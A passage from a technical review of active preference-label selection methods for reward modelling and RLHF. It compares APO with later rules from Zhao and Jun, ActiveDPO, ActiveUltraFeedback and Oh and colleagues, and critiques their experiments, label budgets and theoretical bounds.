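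Zhao and Jun therefore set a different goal: the model should predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. Their criterion chooses the share of labels λ_z that each pair receives so as to minimize

max over z of ‖z‖ / |zᵀθ*|

where ‖z‖ is the uncertainty score under that allocation. The classical criterion behind APO, called G-optimal design, has only the numerator. Dividing by the true reward difference directs labels to close pairs, and also to other pairs that help to settle them.

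Since θ* is unknown, their algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a warm-up that covers all directions, then repeatedly computes an allocation from its current estimate and drops the pairs it has settled. Finally, it sends all the queries from these rounds to labellers again, because the confidence bound requires data whose selection did not depend on the labels.

With high probability, the final model is right on every pair. Up to logarithms, the main term in the number of labels is the square of the smallest value the criterion can reach. Zhao and Jun prove that no method that is reliable on all such problems can make this term much smaller. The remaining factor depends on how lopsided the true preferences are, and it is about 30 times larger when reward differences reach 5 than when they stay below 1. The warm-up requires a known lower limit on the sigmoid's slope at the true weights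 and needs more labels as that limit shrinks, so their method still has the problem that κ describes.

A simpler greedy version takes the half-width of each pair's interval, subtracts the size of the estimated reward difference, and queries the pair with the largest result. In the case above, the result is 2 − 3 = −1 for the clear pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the close one, so the greedy version queries the close pair.

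Zhao and Jun compare this greedy rule with APO's on a problem with d pairs in separate directions. All the reward differences are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. APO's rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels before every preference is clear. The greedy rule stops querying the easy pairs once it has settled them, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, APO's rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

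This comparison favours the greedy rule partly because it counts every mistake equally. Getting the last pair wrong reduces the reward by only 0.1, and if ε were 0.01, the greedy rule would use about 10,000 labels to avoid a loss of 0.01. A developer who cares about the reward lost might sensibly leave such a pair unsettled. A stronger objection to APO is that it uses many labels on the other 99 pairs after their answers are clear, which improves neither the ranking nor the policy's choices.

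## What the experiments show

Das and colleagues tested the batch version of APO on two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2b, and it beat uniform sampling (Random) on both. Later researchers got less favourable results when they used APO's rule as a baseline for their own methods or tested related rules instead.

### Film reviews with GPT-2

The first experiment aimed to train a model to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier acted as the labeller, marking the more positive of two completions as preferred. Das and colleagues built 10,000 labelled pairs this way, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the preferred reviews and took their features from that model.

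APO's reward model was more accurate on the test pairs with 400 labels (5% of the 8,000 training pairs) than Random's was with 3,200 (40%).

Das and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on each reward model. APO's reward model had used 10% of the labels, and Random's had used 40%, the share at which it was most accurate. The classifier scored the policies' outputs against those of the SFT policy:

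| Method | Win rate against the SFT policy |
|---|---|
| APO | 72% |
| AE-DPO (Mehta and colleagues) | 62% |
| APL (Muldrew and colleagues) | 56% |
| Random | 54% |

The policy trained on randomly chosen comparisons hardly improved on the SFT policy, even with 3,200 noise-free labels. That is a weak result for such a simple task, and the PPO settings may explain it as much as the choice of labels does. The main text gives no label budget for AE-DPO or APL. Both methods were designed for DPO rather than PPO, so part of the performance gap between them and APO may come from the training method.

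The labels were also easier to learn from than people's choices, because the classifier always picked the better response, however small the difference. Under the BTL model, a human labeller picks almost at random between two nearly equal responses.

### Dialogue with Gemma-2b

The second experiment used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of people's choices between two assistant responses. Das and colleagues kept the single-turn conversations and reused the existing labels. A reward model based on Mistral-7b scored both responses in each pair, and they sorted the pairs into three groups by the difference. The 2024 text also gives the approximate size of each group:

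| Score of the preferred response minus the other | Pairs available | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| 1 to 3 | 6,500 | 2,500 |
| More than 3 | 3,300 | 1,000 |

This selection raised the share of close pairs from 43% to 56%. Das and colleagues chose it to show the importance of careful selection, and write that random sampling is "more likely to hurt the performance in such a setting". The experiment therefore shows how APO performs on a pool chosen to be hard for random sampling.

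The three groups also exclude all pairs where the rejected response scored more than 1 point above the preferred one. The reward model's scores conflict most with the human labels in those pairs, and some of the labels are probably mistakes. A real labelling queue would include such pairs.

The weighting may have hurt Random more than APO because APO favours pairs with large feature differences. If responses with very different features also tend to differ more in quality, APO would pick more of the clear pairs, where labels are more reliable. Random took more than half of its labels from the close group. Counting the pairs APO took from each group would test this explanation, but Das and colleagues do not report those counts.

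APO's reward model was more accurate than Random's at the budgets tested, up to 4,000 labels. Accuracy was also higher when the same budget was split into 20 batches instead of 5. With more batches, APO updates its record of past comparisons more often. But the 2024 appendix shows that the reward model was also trained for ten passes after each batch, so it received 200 passes with 20 batches and 50 with 5. The extra training alone could explain the higher accuracy with 20 batches.

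After PPO, APO's policy beat the SFT policy on 55% of test prompts, while the policy from randomly chosen comparisons beat it on 40%. By this measure, RLHF improved the model modestly with APO but made it worse with random selection.

The 2024 text reports that APO beat Random 60:40 in both experiments. That figure comes from comparing their responses directly on the same prompts, while the final version compares each policy with the SFT policy.

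### Judges, repeated runs and the proved bound

The Mistral-7b reward model that sorted the training pairs also judged the final responses. Sorting the pairs this way does not by itself favour APO, but the win rates depend on a single model's preferences. In the IMDb experiment, the sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the final scores. This is a fair test of whether training recovers a known reward, but it does not show whether people would prefer the results.

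Neither the final text nor the 2024 appendix mentions random seeds, repeated runs or error bars. With 2,000 test prompts, the sampling error of a 55% win rate is about one percentage point, so the choice of test prompts cannot explain a 15-point difference, but variation between training runs might. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-2B three times per setting on the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH. Random's win rate had standard deviations of 20 and 32 points under two of the four judges. That paper used DPO, and PPO may be more or less stable, but a single run per method would be weak evidence.

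The proved bound does not explain APO's gains either. Das and colleagues do not state the number of features, d, but even if it is 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, d√(κ/T) is about 84 with S = 1 and T = 800 labels, while the largest possible gap is 2.

With 768 features, 400 labels provide no information about at least 368 independent directions. The reward model can still be accurate if most of the difference between positive and negative reviews lies along a few directions. That seems likely for sentiment, but the theorem does not assume it.

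The experiments also measured average performance, while the theorems concern the worst prompt. The 2024 text presents the IMDb result as illustrating the theorem about uniform sampling, but in that theorem's example the learner fails on one rare prompt. Such a failure would hardly change an average over 2,000 test pairs.

### Later tests that included APO

Zhao and Jun tested APO under conditions close to those its theory assumes. They trained a linear reward on features from a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Their version of APO used the score from Algorithm 1, which accounts for the sigmoid's slope. They requested labels from Anthropic-HH in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs.

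Their greedy rule, which selects pairs whose better response is still unclear, predicted held-out choices more accurately than APO and four other rules, including Random. They show the scores as curves and do not discuss how APO compared with Random. The test is evidence that a better rule than APO exists, even with linear rewards and fixed features, but it does not show how many labels APO saves.

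Another rule, D-optimal design, picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of H. It did well early and then improved slowly. Sampling the pairs with the smallest estimated reward difference started slowly and caught up later. This suggests that covering new directions matters most at first, and that close pairs become more useful once the learner has a reasonable estimate of the reward. APO's rule is similar to D-optimal design, so it may also be most useful with small budgets.

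Zhao and Jun also tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses without retraining the language model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, each method's reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the picks. Zhao and Jun compared the methods by their gain in average score over picking a response at random, so a gain of 1.1 for the greedy rule against 1.0 for APO would be a 10% relative improvement. The results favoured the greedy rule over all five baselines at three label budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero.

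Their synthetic test is less informative about APO. Of its 100 pairs, 60 were easy, with feature differences of length 1, and 40 were hard, with feature differences of length 0.15. APO's score grows with this length, so the test steers APO away from the hard pairs. With 10,048 and 20,000 labels, their experimental-design algorithm determined the preferred response for more pairs than APO or the other baselines did. But those budgets allow at least 100 labels per pair, far more than a developer would normally buy.

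*ActiveDPO*, published at ICLR 2026, compares APO with Random, the rule by Muldrew and colleagues, and a new rule. The experiments cover Reddit summaries and long-form question answering, with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each round, the selection rule picks 50 pairs from 3,000 and DPO trains the model on them. The new rule generally gave the highest average reward, although the methods were close by the last round on one model and dataset. APO's results were inconsistent across settings, and the rule by Muldrew and colleagues did worse than Random on Llama-2.

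*ActiveDPO* attributes APO's inconsistency to its assumption of linear rewards, but APO was also at a disadvantage because it kept its old responses, as in its original design, while the new method generated fresh ones from the latest model in every round. Some of the difference may therefore come from the older responses rather than the selection rule.

The new rule is close to APO's and uses the same kind of uncertainty score, but it makes three changes to address weaknesses in APO's batch version. It replaces the fixed features, which go out of date, with gradients, which measure how the model's implied reward would change if its weights changed. It scales every gradient to the same length to avoid favoring long vectors, and it updates its record after each pick within a batch to avoid near-duplicates. Computing the gradients requires a forward and a backward pass through the language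 model for every candidate pair.

*ActiveDPO* also objects to methods that choose data for a separate reward model, because a better reward model may not lead to a better policy after reinforcement learning. It tested two versions of Gemma-2B, each fine-tuned on different data. One of three preference datasets gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other, so which training data is useful depends on the model. The objection applies only partly to APO's IMDb experiment, which took its features from the SFT model that PPO later trained but kept them fixed while the policy changed.

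### Choosing pairs with large quality gaps

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models respond to each prompt, chose one pair of responses per prompt, and used a large language model to label each pair. They did not run APO, and because every prompt in the pool eventually gets a label, their system chooses responses but not prompts.

Two new rules look for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One draws two random samples from the model's uncertain reward estimates, then takes the best response under the first sample and the worst under the second. The other makes an optimistic estimate of the chance that one response in a pair beats the other, then picks the pair with the highest estimate. Across four datasets, these rules gave better average results than earlier ones, for both reward models and fine-tuned models. They matched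 or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

The closest rule to APO in their comparison is InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest uncertainty interval. InfoMax measures uncertainty in the preference probability, whereas APO measures it in the reward. The two pairs in the earlier example have estimated reward differences of 3 ± 2 and 0.2 ± 0.5, so APO queries the first. Their probability intervals are 0.26 and 0.24 wide, so InfoMax scores them almost equally. The new rules' advantage over InfoMax therefore does not show that they would beat APO.

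### When Random is hard to beat

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps generating new responses to label. Their active rule is a version of the entropy-and-margin rule by Muldrew and colleagues. They did not test APO's rule.

The experiments covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with three seeds per setting. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels and judged the results. The experiments also compared each model's accuracy on standard benchmarks before and after training, to check whether it had lost general ability.

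Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows seven of the 27 combinations, with standard deviations over seeds. Benchmark changes are in percentage points.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, Random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, Random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
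| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 ± 19.9% | 75.9 ± 20.2% | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9 ± 32.3% | 97.4 ± 0.4% | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 73.7 ± 38.7% | 96.5 ± 0.3% | −11.5 ± 16.0 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
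| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0% | 43.9 ± 34.1% | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0 ± 3.1% | 56.0 ± 10.5% | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |

The active rule's clearest benefit was on harmlessness, where Gemma-2B lost much of its general ability in some Random runs but not in the active ones. Oh and colleagues say the benefit is much smaller for stronger models, but in their results it is almost as large for Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge. On general instructions, Llama's average benchmark accuracy fell sharply under the active rule when DeBERTa was the judge, and under Random when Skywork was the judge. With three seeds per setting, one bad run can produce an average loss this large, so the evidence that active selection prevents collapse is weak.

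The collapses also show that a reward model's win rates can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%. A Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels responded to a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. *ActiveDPO* used the same DeBERTa reward model both to label comparisons and to score responses in its question-answering experiments, so those results call for some caution.

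A cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with Random, a roughly 20-fold difference. If the active rule reduced the number of expert labels needed, the three extra minutes on one GPU would cost little compared with a batch of those labels. These timings do not apply to APO with a fixed encoder, which can compute its features once and reuse them.

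### Why the results differ

One important difference is probably where the response pairs come from. Das and colleagues chose from fixed pools, where Random can select pairs that resemble ones already labeled. In online DPO, the model generates new responses throughout training, so even random selection includes new material. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is why Random does so well.

The label budgets differ too. APO's largest reported saving on IMDb came with 400 labels. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps on batches of 64 pairs, which is about 10,000 labels if each pair was used for four updates, as their settings suggest. A learner with that many labels has less to gain from choosing which pairs to label.

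APO's record of past comparisons is also more useful with fixed features than in DPO, where training the network makes the record outdated. The rule in the online test keeps no such record, so its failure is weak evidence about how APO would perform.

The disagreement over close and clear pairs may come from different aims. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and close pairs are the last ones it gets right. Melikidze and colleagues mainly want data that improves a language model, which may learn more from a clear contrast between a good and a bad response than from a near tie. Their 30 models also produce many such contrasts, while two responses from a single SFT policy are often similar.
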